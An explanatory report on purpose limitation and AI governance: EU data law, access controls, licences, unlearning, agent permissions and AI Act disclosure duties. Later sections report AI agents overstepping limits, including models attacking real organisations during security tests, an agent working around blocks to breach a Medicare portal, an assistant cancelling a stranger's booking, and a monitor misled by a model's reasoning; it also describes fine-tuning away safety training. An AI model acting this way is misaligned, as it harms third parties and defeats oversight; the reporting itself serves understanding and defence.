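1. Anyone who trains or reuses a model establishes why the training data was collected and checks that the model's purpose fits.
2. Before training, they assess what else people could do with the model, including uses they don't intend.
3. If those possible uses include high-risk ones, they register the model with a central authority, which lists it in a public database.
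4. If they want to publish a registered model for anyone to download, they wait for the authority's permission. The authority may require them to offer *hosted access* instead, so that others can send the model queries but can't copy it.

Registration would also cover powerful open models and those that could affect many people, for instance through office software. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest giving supervision to the European Commission's AI Office and recording purposes in the database the AI Act already requires for high-risk systems.

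The proposal would protect the tenant in a way that current law may not. Suppose the software company trains its fraud model on claims from 50 benefits offices, removes anything that could identify a claimant, and sells landlords a version that predicts which tenants will cause trouble. The landlords would never receive a claims record, but the proposal would still make the sale illegal because the offices collected the data to handle benefits.

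### Beneficial reuse, vague purposes and other objections

A strict reading of the rule for models would forbid some beneficial new uses. For example, a model trained on phone location data that a company collected to run its network might help health officials predict the course of an epidemic. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier elsewhere refer to "compatible" purposes, which would allow more uses but would also bring back the GDPR's flexible test. Here, though, an authority could check the answer against a public register. Letting that authority grant explicit exceptions for uses with a clear public benefit would probably work better than a flexible definition.

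Developers could also defeat the rule by choosing a broad purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example of a purpose is "medical care", which might cover anything from diagnosing a patient to deciding which treatments her insurer will pay for. But with a very narrow purpose, a hospital would have to seek approval for every small change. The proposal sets no standard for how specific a purpose must be, and experience with the GDPR suggests organisations will prefer broad ones.

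Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the rule would help research, because volunteers will be more willing to donate data if they trust that it won't reach an insurer. They would register and limit a research model only after its training, to avoid burdening the project itself. Their argument is plausible for hospital studies, but much less so for researchers who work with old datasets whose purpose nobody recorded, or with text from millions of websites. People wrote that text for many different purposes, but not to train a language model. If their purposes count, the rule would prohibit most language models, but if only the purpose of the company that gathered the text counts, the company can choose any purpose it likes.

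Enforcement may be the hardest part. A file containing a model is easy to copy, and an insurer that builds the voice model into a larger system may never display or store the psychiatric estimate, so an inspector would have to know what to look for. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier complain that authorities already fail to enforce the GDPR's purpose rule, and their own rule would give authorities many more models to watch. Hosted access would help because the hospital could refuse unsuitable customers, however well licences and technical restrictions work for downloadable models. The proposal is therefore strongest for models trained on sensitive data that a hospital or public office holds, which have a clear original purpose and an institution that can control access.

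### The data omnibus and AI training

Meanwhile, EU governments want to make it easier to train AI on personal data. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU agreed its position on the part of the Commission's omnibus package that would amend the GDPR. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German report on the agreed text, a new Article 88bis would state that organisations may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a *legitimate interest*. This existing legal ground, in Article 6 of the GDPR, lets an organisation use personal data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate reason and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh that reason.

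Six months earlier, the Council's own presidency, which rotates between governments and leads their negotiations, had recommended dropping the article. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April working paper, the presidency wrote that data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI developers can rely on legitimate interest, so the article would add no legal certainty. Several governments also worried about singling out one technology in a law meant to apply to all technologies, and about favouring one legal ground over the others.

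By 22 June, the preamble to a draft position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), stated that processing personal data for AI "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest", where appropriate. It kept the exception for cases where people's interests or rights, particularly those of children, outweigh that interest. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that a vote planned for the end of June did not take place because a group of governments led by Germany wanted more time.

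Supporters of the October agreement mainly give economic reasons. White reports that the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, whose government held the presidency by then, said the package as a whole would reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation. His colleague Helen McEntee said it would maintain "high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). KIberblick notes that many developers already rely on legitimate interest to train AI but that lawyers dispute whether they may. An explicit article would largely settle that dispute.

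The Austrian privacy group noyb sees the agreement as a gift to large technology companies. In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder Max Schrems called the agreement "digital expropriation". The group argues that the text would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, even of messages people wrote decades ago. It adds that most European companies have neither the data nor the money to benefit as much as their American competitors.

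"Automatically" seems too strong. KIberblick reports that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because the article refers to a legal ground that requires it. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) likewise describes Article 6 as the continuing legal basis. But noyb has a point about the safeguards, because the right to object and the duty to take protective measures mentioned in the Council's text are already in the GDPR. A regulator might also hesitate to find against a company's AI training once legislators had named it a legitimate interest.

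A legal ground also doesn't settle the question of purpose. The June draft said that the GDPR's other provisions would remain unaffected, which would include purpose limitation. If the final law keeps to that, a company that collected messages to deliver them would still have to show that training a model on them is a compatible purpose. Its users could fairly say they never expected that use. The danger is that companies will treat "AI" as a purpose, when it is a technique that can serve almost any purpose, from catching bank fraud to choosing job applicants. Permission to use data for AI therefore does little to specify what the resulting models will do.

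Other parts of the Council's position, including one on pseudonymised data, could widen the gap that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe. In pseudonymised data, a code replaces a person's name. KIberblick reports that such data would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it. If the hospital sent coded recordings to a company that couldn't trace the patients, the GDPR's purpose rule might not bind that company. The rule would apply again if the company passed the recordings to someone who could identify the patients.

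The June draft also confirmed that organisations may reuse data for scientific research without a compatibility test, subject to safeguards. That helps medicine, but unless someone also limits how the resulting model is used, a research project could lead to a commercial product that patients would never have agreed to.

Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, though not all for privacy reasons. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Germany had wanted to exempt some companies from the GDPR altogether. Estonia, like Bulgaria and Latvia, had objected during the negotiations to a special rule for AI. Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify their use of real people's data.

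The European Parliament has not yet taken a position. Its two lead negotiators are working through more than 1,500 amendments and disagree on the basics. Ströbele Romero quotes the social democrat Marina Kaljurand as refusing any compromise on data protection. The conservative Aura Salla believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only then.

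## Can a limit on purpose be enforced in software?

Whatever the EU's legislators decide about AI training, a limit on purpose works only if it is enforced each time a person or program uses the data or the model. Software can partly do this by checking who is making a request, what they want and what purpose they give, and refusing requests the rule doesn't allow. But it can't verify that the stated purpose is genuine or predict what people will do with the answer. Almost any technical limit can also be switched off, often by the organisation it is meant to restrain.

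### Purpose labels and access rules

Most databases control access by role, so a caseworker can open a claim that a receptionist can't. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (2005), by Ji-Won Byun, Elisa Bertino and Ninghui Li, proposes checking the purpose of access as well. Under this scheme, the organisation labels each item of data with the purposes it may and may not be used for. Anyone who wants the data must state a purpose, and the system checks that their role entitles them to state that purpose and that the label allows it.

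The invented benefits office could write this rule for its fraud scores:

> Show a fraud score only if the stated purpose is "check a housing claim", the person asking is a caseworker, and the claim is open and assigned to her. Refuse every other request, and record them all.

Suppose someone in the debt recovery team asks for the scores of every tenant in arrears. The system refuses because she isn't a caseworker and debt recovery isn't an allowed purpose. Now suppose a caseworker opens a claim assigned to her, sees a high score, and types "probable fraud" into the case notes, which the debt team can read. The system allows this because her request met every condition, but the office has still ended up using the score for debt recovery.

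The office could close this gap by hiding the notes from the debt team, but then the team wouldn't learn that a tenant is in hospital. The rule is also easy to change, because a database administrator could add "recover debts" to the allowed purposes in a minute if the director asked. If the office's data protection officer had to approve each change, the director would at least have to explain the new purpose to someone outside her chain of command.

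### Following data through a large company

In a large company, thousands of programs copy, combine and summarise data, so a rule at the original database covers only the first step. In 2022 the news site Motherboard published a leaked document in which Facebook engineers compared user data to ink poured into a lake, which can't be put back in the bottle. The company replied that the document didn't describe its full privacy controls.

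Data-flow controls are meant to keep the label attached to data as it moves. Meta, Facebook's owner, described its version in *How Meta enforces purpose limitation via Privacy Aware Infrastructure at scale* (2024). Engineers label data at its source, and the system checks the labels whenever a program moves the data. If a program tries to write restricted data to a place without a matching restriction, the system can record the violation or block it. Engineers usually start by recording violations, because blocking them immediately could break services people rely on.

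In the benefits office, such a system could stop a program from copying fraud scores into the debt team's database. It would miss the caseworker's typed note, since "probable fraud" carries no label, and any other data that nobody labelled. Engineers can remove the restriction by marking a data flow as an exception, which is sometimes reasonable, for example when a report contains only monthly totals. But each exception relies on an engineer's judgment about purpose, often made under pressure to get a product working.

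### Can a computer work out what a purpose allows?

With labels, the computer does not have to interpret a purpose, because people have already decided what each label covers. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, considered whether software could do more of this interpretation itself. They studied systems that profile people or personalise services, and examined two GDPR rules, purpose limitation and *data minimisation*, the second of which requires organisations to use no more personal data than their purpose needs.

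An organisation can write its purposes in a standard machine-readable format and define which purposes include which others. The purposes are then explicit, but they can still be broad. Biega and Finck regard specifying a purpose as largely a matter of skilled legal drafting. A video service that can't rely on "improving user experience" could probably write "provide personalized video recommendations" instead and carry on as before. They consider the GDPR's ban on incompatible uses a stronger constraint. For example, a shop that collects an address for billing can't use it to recommend products by location.

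A program would need a measurable test of compatibility to enforce that ban automatically. Biega and Finck suggest one for systems whose purpose is to improve a service. The organisation expresses each purpose as a performance measure, and two purposes are compatible if their measures tend to rise together. Their example is an outdoor shop that collects ratings to recommend hiking gear and later wants to recommend hiking clothes. If the same data improves both kinds of recommendation, the second use may be compatible with the first.

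Biega and Finck warn that correlations can be spurious, but real ones pose a worse problem. Suppose tenants with high fraud scores also tend to pay their rent late. Data that improves the fraud check would then also improve a landlord's screening tool, and the two purposes would count as compatible under the test. Compatibility under the GDPR's own test also depends on the consequences for the tenant and what she could expect when she handed over her data, neither of which a correlation measures.

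Data minimisation looks easier to compute than a limit on purpose, because engineers can train a model on less data and see how much worse it performs. Biega and Finck cite research on search, translation and image recognition in which each additional batch of data helped less than the one before. In other studies, recommendations stayed fairly accurate even after researchers shuffled search queries or ratings between users' profiles.

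Suppose the fraud model finds 150 of the 200 wrongly paid claims when the software company trains it on ten years of records, and 149 when it uses two years. The company can measure the difference, but the law doesn't specify whether finding one extra claim a month makes eight more years of tenants' records "necessary". Biega and Finck also report that cutting data affects some people and groups more than others, so the two-year model might make more mistakes about tenants with unusual incomes, even though its total is almost the same. If the company also deletes details such as ethnicity, auditors will find it harder to check for discrimination.

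A performance test could even reward poor engineering. Biega and Finck point out that a company could justify collecting more data by choosing an algorithm that needs more, or by being bad at predicting which data will help. They conclude that both principles remain useful but need much more concrete guidance, and that automated checks may often be too burdensome. They also knew of no way to test from outside whether a company keeps to its stated purpose of improving a service.

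Training on less data has one advantage over access rules, because a model can't reveal a record it never received. But it may still infer what the company left out. For example, a model trained without nationality data may partly reconstruct nationality from names and addresses. Even a model trained on very little data can serve a new purpose, and whoever controls the training can include the missing data next time.

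### Licences and terms of use

When data or a model leaves an organisation, its owner often relies on a licence to limit how it is used. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (Benjamin, Gagnon and colleagues, 2019) found that the most important terms were unclear in the licences of datasets widely used in AI research. Many licences banned commercial use, but it was unclear whether the ban covered basic research by a company's employee, or research that a university later patents. Some allowed only "research", although research is often the first step towards a product. Others required people to share derived works on the same terms, but it was unclear whether a trained model counts as a derived work.

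Vague licence terms disadvantage careful developers, who avoid data they could lawfully use while less scrupulous competitors take it. Benjamin and colleagues proposed standard licence wording with definitions suited to machine learning. Clearer wording would help people who want to comply, but it can't force others to.

Companies that build generative AI models also attach terms, which typically ban uses such as spreading disinformation. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that American courts would enforce many of them. They start with copyright, which normally gives a licence its force. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces and that determine its output. They think copyright largely doesn't protect the weights, and doesn't protect the output either, so the developer may have nothing to license.

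A developer could sue for breach of contract instead. But some American courts refuse to enforce contracts that ban copying material that copyright law allows people to copy. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so if a user posts a model's output online, the contract does not bind a stranger who finds it there.

Henderson and Lemley wrote that developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or a court order to enforce these terms. Developers had obvious opportunities to do so, since the terms of openly available image generators almost universally prohibited making intimate images of people without their consent, and many people made them anyway. When a case did reach court, San Francisco's city attorney brought it rather than a developer.

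They don't think all such terms should be enforceable, because companies also use them to obstruct competitors, and the terms can deter honest research. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to ban. That seems right for serious harms, since a company can rewrite or waive its own terms at any time. Their doubts apply less to the benefits office, which could negotiate a contract that forbids the software company to reuse the office's claims data and sets a penalty for doing so. The company would have agreed to those terms knowingly, and the office would have a reason to sue if it found out about a breach.

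### Screening requests and training models to refuse

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can enforce a usage policy without going to court. Automated checks can examine what users send and what the model produces, block some of it, and alert staff who can suspend an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. Screening stops some misuse, but a list of disrupted operations can't show how much goes undetected.

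Screening works best when the content itself is suspicious. Henderson and Lemley point out that an email written to steal someone's password may look identical to a harmless one. Similarly, a caseworker could request a summary of a tenant's payment history to check a claim or to do a favour for a landlord she knows. Because the wording is the same in both cases, the software has no basis for allowing one request and blocking the other.

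Developers also train models to refuse certain requests by giving them examples of what to decline and rewarding them for declining it. Unlike a separate check, this training is part of the model, so it stays in place wherever the model is used. But the model also has trouble recognizing a purpose that the user hides, and an overly cautious model may refuse a caseworker's legitimate questions about fraud.

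The developer can relax its screening for chosen customers or for its own tests. More people can tamper with refusals, because anyone who can train the model further may be able to remove them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. OpenAI ran that model itself and offered further training as a service, so it could at least inspect the examples customers submitted.

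### When the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that chance. Anyone can copy the file and run the model on their own computer, so requests no longer pass through the developer's systems. The developer can't see them, screen them or suspend the person making them. Users can leave out any screening software supplied with the model, and they can train away the model's refusals in private. The developer also can't recall the model, because releasing a safer version doesn't delete the copies people already have. The developer is left with only the licence, which has the weaknesses that Henderson and Lemley describe.

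They add that there was no reliable way to prevent harmful changes to a published model, though researchers were trying to make such changes harder. The most promising approach may be to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The resulting models resisted attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens, or fragments of text, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They could still use the information if someone supplied it with a question. The method is less suited to limiting ordinary purposes, because checking a housing claim takes much the same knowledge as screening a tenant.

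Public weights can also help an organisation keep to its purposes. If the benefits office ran a published model on its own computers, it wouldn't have to send claims to an outside company that might reuse them. This would give the office more control over its tenants' data, though the developer would no longer control the model.

### Deleting a model, or making it forget

If an organisation trains a model on data it had no right to use, it can delete the data and still benefit from the model. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has therefore required companies to delete the models too. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app Everalbum had to delete facial recognition models that it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the commission reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose weight-loss app had collected children's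 data without their parents' permission. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that European authorities could order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model where a milder measure wouldn't be enough.

Deletion is a serious penalty because it can destroy years of work, and the threat gives companies a reason to check where their data came from. But an order binds only the companies it names. It can't retrieve weights that other people have downloaded or reverse decisions that customers made with the model. To comply, a company also has to know which of its models it trained on the data, and without a record of where the data went, it may not know.

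Deleting a whole model is excessive when only a few records are a problem, for example because one person has withdrawn her consent. Ideally, the company would remove only the influence of those records. Biega and Finck wrote that complete removal often required retraining the model from scratch, which was expensive and caused considerable environmental harm.

A company can reduce that cost by planning ahead. *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, proposes splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. Suppose the software company has claims from 50 benefits offices and trains one small model on each office's records. If one office withdraws its data, the company discards that office's model and keeps the other 49. However, the 50 small models may be less accurate than one model trained on all the records.

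Large language models are harder to divide in this way, so researchers have tried adjusting them after training instead. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich trained a model to stop producing details from the Harry Potter books, and the knowledge seemed to be gone. Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested the same model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) and found that it answered questions about Harry Potter roughly as well as the original, and had lost some knowledge of related subjects. An organisation that promises to remove information about someone from a model should therefore have to show more than that the model no longer mentions that person.

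### Least privilege for agents

An agent can break a purpose limit without reading anything it shouldn't. Suppose the benefits office lets an agent look up tenants' addresses and send emails. Each permission is reasonable, but together they allow the agent to email a tenant's new address to a former partner. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which covers the data an agent can reach, from "action control", which covers what the agent may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them. Action control applies at the moment the agent acts.

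The main principle for setting these limits is *least privilege*, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in 1975. They wrote that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. The office could apply this principle to an agent that asks tenants for missing documents.

| Limit | Setting for the agent | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
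| Least privilege | Can read contact details and lists of missing documents, but not fraud scores or payment records | Revealing a score or stopping a payment |
| Separate credentials | Has its own account, which expires every evening, and never uses a caseworker's login | Reaching everything a caseworker can open, or leaving a log that blames her |
| Spending and time limits | Can send 200 messages and run for one hour a day | Sending thousands of mistaken letters overnight |
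| Approval for irreversible steps | Can suggest closing a claim, but only a caseworker can close it | Ending someone's housing support by mistake |

These limits must be enforced by systems the agent can't change. If the office writes "do not open fraud scores" in the agent's instructions, it depends on the agent to obey. It should instead give the agent's account no access to the scores, so that the database blocks any attempt to open them. Approval depends on a person's attention, so the office should reserve it for a few serious steps.

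Even under least privilege, an agent can cause harm using the permissions it has, such as by sending the right tenant a letter with the wrong deadline. Staff can also undo the limits by giving an agent broader access when it gets stuck, which is tempting because the extra access often solves the immediate problem.

Enforcing a limit on purpose can also depend on other organisations' systems. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. The man could have required the assistant to get his approval for each change, but the booking company was better placed to prevent the harm by letting customers cancel only their own reservations.

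### Four tests that reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model was given a fictional target and told to retrieve secret information. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. All four tests came from the same outside partner, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

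The testers had therefore said the models were isolated without making sure they were. They had set no limit on targets, because the instructions didn't specify which systems the models could attack.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it identified the accounts as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

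Anthropic reran parts of three of these cases with altered information to see what might have stopped the models. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that a clear statement of the permitted targets would have helped. But Mythos 5 behaved much the same when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The internal model's restraint may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

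Newer models did better, but not well enough to rely on instructions alone. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

Anthropic believes, probably correctly, that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, but technical isolation can also fail. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Some tasks also need the internet. In a separate test described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

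### The Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government website in June 2026 had also been given internet access deliberately. OpenAI's researchers had asked it to study public spending on medicine, a task unrelated to hacking. In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had met repeated blocks and found a way around them. It got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where it reached non-public files and wrote files to a server. The government believed that the agent had seen no personal information, but was still investigating.

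Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Neither the purpose of the research nor any control at OpenAI had prevented that attempt, so the institute's security apparently stopped it, but the Medicare portal had a security flaw.

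A list of approved websites might not have prevented the breach, because a portal that publishes Medicare statistics is an obvious place to research medical spending. OpenAI would also have needed to limit what the agent could do on each site, or to watch it closely enough to stop it when it began working around the blocks.

Nobody was watching that closely. Information Age reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, almost two months after it happened. The company emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and its staff didn't see the message until the next day. A security researcher quoted in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) advised other organisations to assume that they couldn't see such behaviour either unless they monitored their agents while the agents were running.

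Monitoring can work, depending on what the monitor relies on. When Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents, new ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated.

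## Who must say that AI is being used, and do they?

The Australian agency behind the Medicare portal learned of the breach from an email that OpenAI sent nearly three months later. People are often in a similar position when an organisation uses AI on them, because they can't see the system and have to rely on someone telling them. They may want to know several things, and an organisation can fully answer one question without answering the others.

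| What the tenant may want to know | Who must answer under the AI Act | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| Am I talking to a machine? | The provider of the chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Did AI make this picture or text? | The deployer, for deepfakes and some text on public matters | 2 August 2026 |
| Did AI help decide my claim? | The benefits office | 2 December 2027 |
| Which AI systems does this office run? | The provider and the office, through an EU database | In practice, 2 December 2027 |

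For example, a chatbot can identify itself without revealing that a different system flagged the tenant's claim. A public list of the office's systems might include the fraud model but wouldn't show whose claims the model had flagged.

### Talking to a machine

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads this article and the related duties. They don't bind the courts, but the national authorities that enforce the Act will probably follow them.

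According to the guidelines, a system is interactive if it can hold a two-way exchange with a person. Chatbots, voice assistants and robotic pets qualify. Spam filters, recommender systems and decision-support tools that run in the background, such as the fraud model, don't.

The exchange must also be direct. If a caseworker drafts an email with AI, reviews it properly and sends it herself, nobody has to mention the AI. But a chatbot that answers on its own still has to identify itself, even if employees occasionally look at the conversations and could step in.

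People must get the notice by the time the exchange begins, in a form likely to catch their attention. The European Commission rejects notices that appear only in the terms and conditions, as well as vague ones such as "Services on this website use AI". Calling the chatbot an "assistant" isn't enough either. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, and the Commission accepts that people stop noticing banners they see too often. But it expects reminders in riskier settings, including complaints handling and long conversations with people in distress. Both could apply to a tenant who asks the chatbot why her rent hasn't arrived.

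Providers may omit the notice if it is obvious that the system is AI. The guidelines limit this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, as does an internal tool for trained staff. A public helpdesk chatbot doesn't qualify, because its users include children, elderly people and others who may not recognise it as AI. That seems right, since knowing that chatbots exist doesn't help someone tell whether they are talking to one.

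Another exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an AI undercover agent. Public authorities other than the police can use this exception too. But a system that lets the public report crimes must always be identified as AI, so the office couldn't hide the use of AI in a hotline for reporting benefit fraud.

AI agents have to disclose more than chatbots do. If the office lets an agent write to tenants for missing documents, the agent must state that it is an AI system and that it acts for the office. A provider often can't predict whom an agent will contact, so the Commission wants agents designed to identify themselves whenever they are reasonably likely to interact with a person.

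### Reading faces and voices

Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. *Emotion recognition* means inferring someone's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face or voice. *Biometric categorisation* means using such data to sort people into groups, for instance by age or gender.

Suppose the office's telephone line used software that guessed from a caller's voice whether she was lying. The office would have to tell her by the start of the call, and it couldn't avoid this by analysing a recording afterwards. This article would only require the office to reveal that the system was operating, but data protection law would require it to explain why. The duty wouldn't cover software that judged her mood from the wording of a letter, because the wording isn't biometric data.

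One of the European Commission's examples is a notice at each entrance to an exhibition room where cameras sort visitors by age. A visitor who dislikes this can skip the room. The tenant has much less choice if the telephone line is her only way to find out what happened to her rent, so a notice on that line would inform her but give her hardly any control.

A notice also doesn't make a banned system lawful. The Act prohibits most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, even if the employer or school discloses it. The police don't have to give notice when the law permits them to use these systems to investigate crimes, subject to safeguards.

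### Deepfakes and text on public matters

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label two kinds of content. One is the *deepfake*, an AI-generated or altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

The European Commission reads "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented person can be a deepfake, but an advertisement in which mice argue about cheese wouldn't need a label. The deployer's intentions don't matter, so a company would have to label a realistic avatar of its chief executive congratulating the staff even if nobody meant to deceive them. Product pictures are harder to classify. Replacing the background of a car advertisement usually doesn't require a label, but making the car look better than it is does.

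People must be able to see or hear the label without special software, so the machine-readable marks that providers must embed in generated content aren't enough. Films, satire and other obviously creative works need only a discreet label that doesn't interfere with enjoying them.

The labelling duty in Article 50(4) has a large gap because it covers only people and organisations that use AI professionally. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it under the article. Neither does a platform that merely hosts it, though the EU's rules for very large platforms may require the largest ones to reduce the risks. A convincing fake could therefore reach millions of people before anyone had to label it under the article.

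The other kind of content is text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. A newspaper's AI-written summary of a town council decision counts, as would the benefits office's web page about new housing rules. A letter to one tenant doesn't count, because it is private correspondence.

Deployers can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The CJEU's charter has a similar exemption for content that staff have verified. The European Commission requires the reviewer to know the subject and, at a minimum, check the facts. Correcting the spelling isn't enough, and any substantive change by AI after approval cancels the exemption. The publisher should make the responsible person or organisation easy to find and contact.

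Like the Court's exemption, this one depends on someone checking the AI's output, and readers can't tell from an unlabelled page whether anyone did. An editor who approves 50 AI-written articles in an afternoon will be tempted to count a quick look as a review, and an authority could probably show otherwise only by asking for her records.

### Telling people about decisions

The duty that matters most to the tenant comes later. Article 26(11), as reproduced on the website of the law firm activeMind.legal, requires deployers to tell people that they are "subject to the use" of a high-risk system that makes, or helps make, decisions about them. This applies to the uses listed in the Act's annex, including public benefits. It includes models that only advise a caseworker, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions often don't cover.

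The article doesn't specify what else the notice should contain, but the Act's preamble, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, recommends stating the system's intended purpose and the type of decisions it makes. Deployers should also mention the right to an explanation, because few people will ask for one if they don't know they can.

Employers have a separate duty under Article 26, which the European Commission summarises as notifying affected workers and their representatives about high-risk systems in the workplace. If the benefits office wanted to use AI to rate its caseworkers, it would have to tell them before it started. The Act doesn't require their consent, but it lets countries adopt laws that protect workers better, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A works council might therefore be able to negotiate over an AI system,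 while the tenants would only be told about one.

The grace period for existing systems, which lets public authorities wait until August 2030, applies to these duties too. Modulos, which sells compliance software, notes that for other deployers it lasts until the system's design changes significantly. The July amendment also widened the grace period. The European Parliament and Council explain in its preamble that eligibility depends on when the first unit of a model reached the market. The office could apparently buy the fraud model in 2029 and still qualify if another office had bought the same model before December 2027.

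### The EU database

The Act also creates a public EU database of high-risk systems, where providers register their products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that public authorities must register their own use of a listed system before they start. If the provider hasn't registered the system, the authority may not use it. This should make the database more complete than a voluntary list, because an authority that doesn't register its use breaks the law.

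Some systems will still be hard to find. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see. Providers can also conclude that a system on the list poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. They must still register it, but the July amendment shortened the entry, and authorities don't have to register their use of such a system. The public might then learn that the product exists but not which offices bought it.

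The registration requirement and the right to an explanation have uncertain starting dates for the same reason. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't postpone the article on registration, but authorities can argue that they have nothing to register until the definition of a high-risk system applies.

### Disclosure law outside the EU

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, a category much like the EU's high-risk systems. Companies must also label generated output and make deepfakes easy to recognise. The maximum fine for failing to notify users is 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 dollars, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any fines.

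Korean law requires advance notice to users, but the user may not be the person who most needs to know. If a company buys a system to screen job applicants, the company is the user. The applicant is an "affected person", and the law offers affected persons no advance notice, only an explanation where that is technically and reasonably possible.

American law is more fragmented. California has banned undisclosed bots since 2019, but only when someone uses one to mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote, so the ban wouldn't cover the benefits office's chatbot. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. New York City has a narrower rule for some hiring tools.

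China puts more responsibility on platforms. Since September 2025, its labelling rules have required visible labels on many kinds of generated content, and platforms must check what users upload for signs that AI made it. This covers deepfakes made by private individuals, which the EU's labelling duty misses. The drawback is that platforms must inspect everyone's posts in a country where the government already censors what people post.

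### How full are the public registers?

Some governments began listing their algorithms before any law required it. An algorithm register usually describes what each system does, what data it uses and which office is responsible. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first well-known city registers in September 2020. Amsterdam's first three entries were systems for checking parked cars, sorting residents' reports about public spaces, and prioritising suspected illegal holiday rentals.

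In *Dutch Comfort* (2021), Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen pointed out that the two registers covered only a limited number of systems. They worried that presenting AI as a routine public service would encourage "ethics theater" while welfare systems elsewhere were harming people. A short list isn't necessarily dishonest, because a city has to start somewhere, but a resident who finds three harmless entries may wrongly conclude that the city uses no harmful systems.

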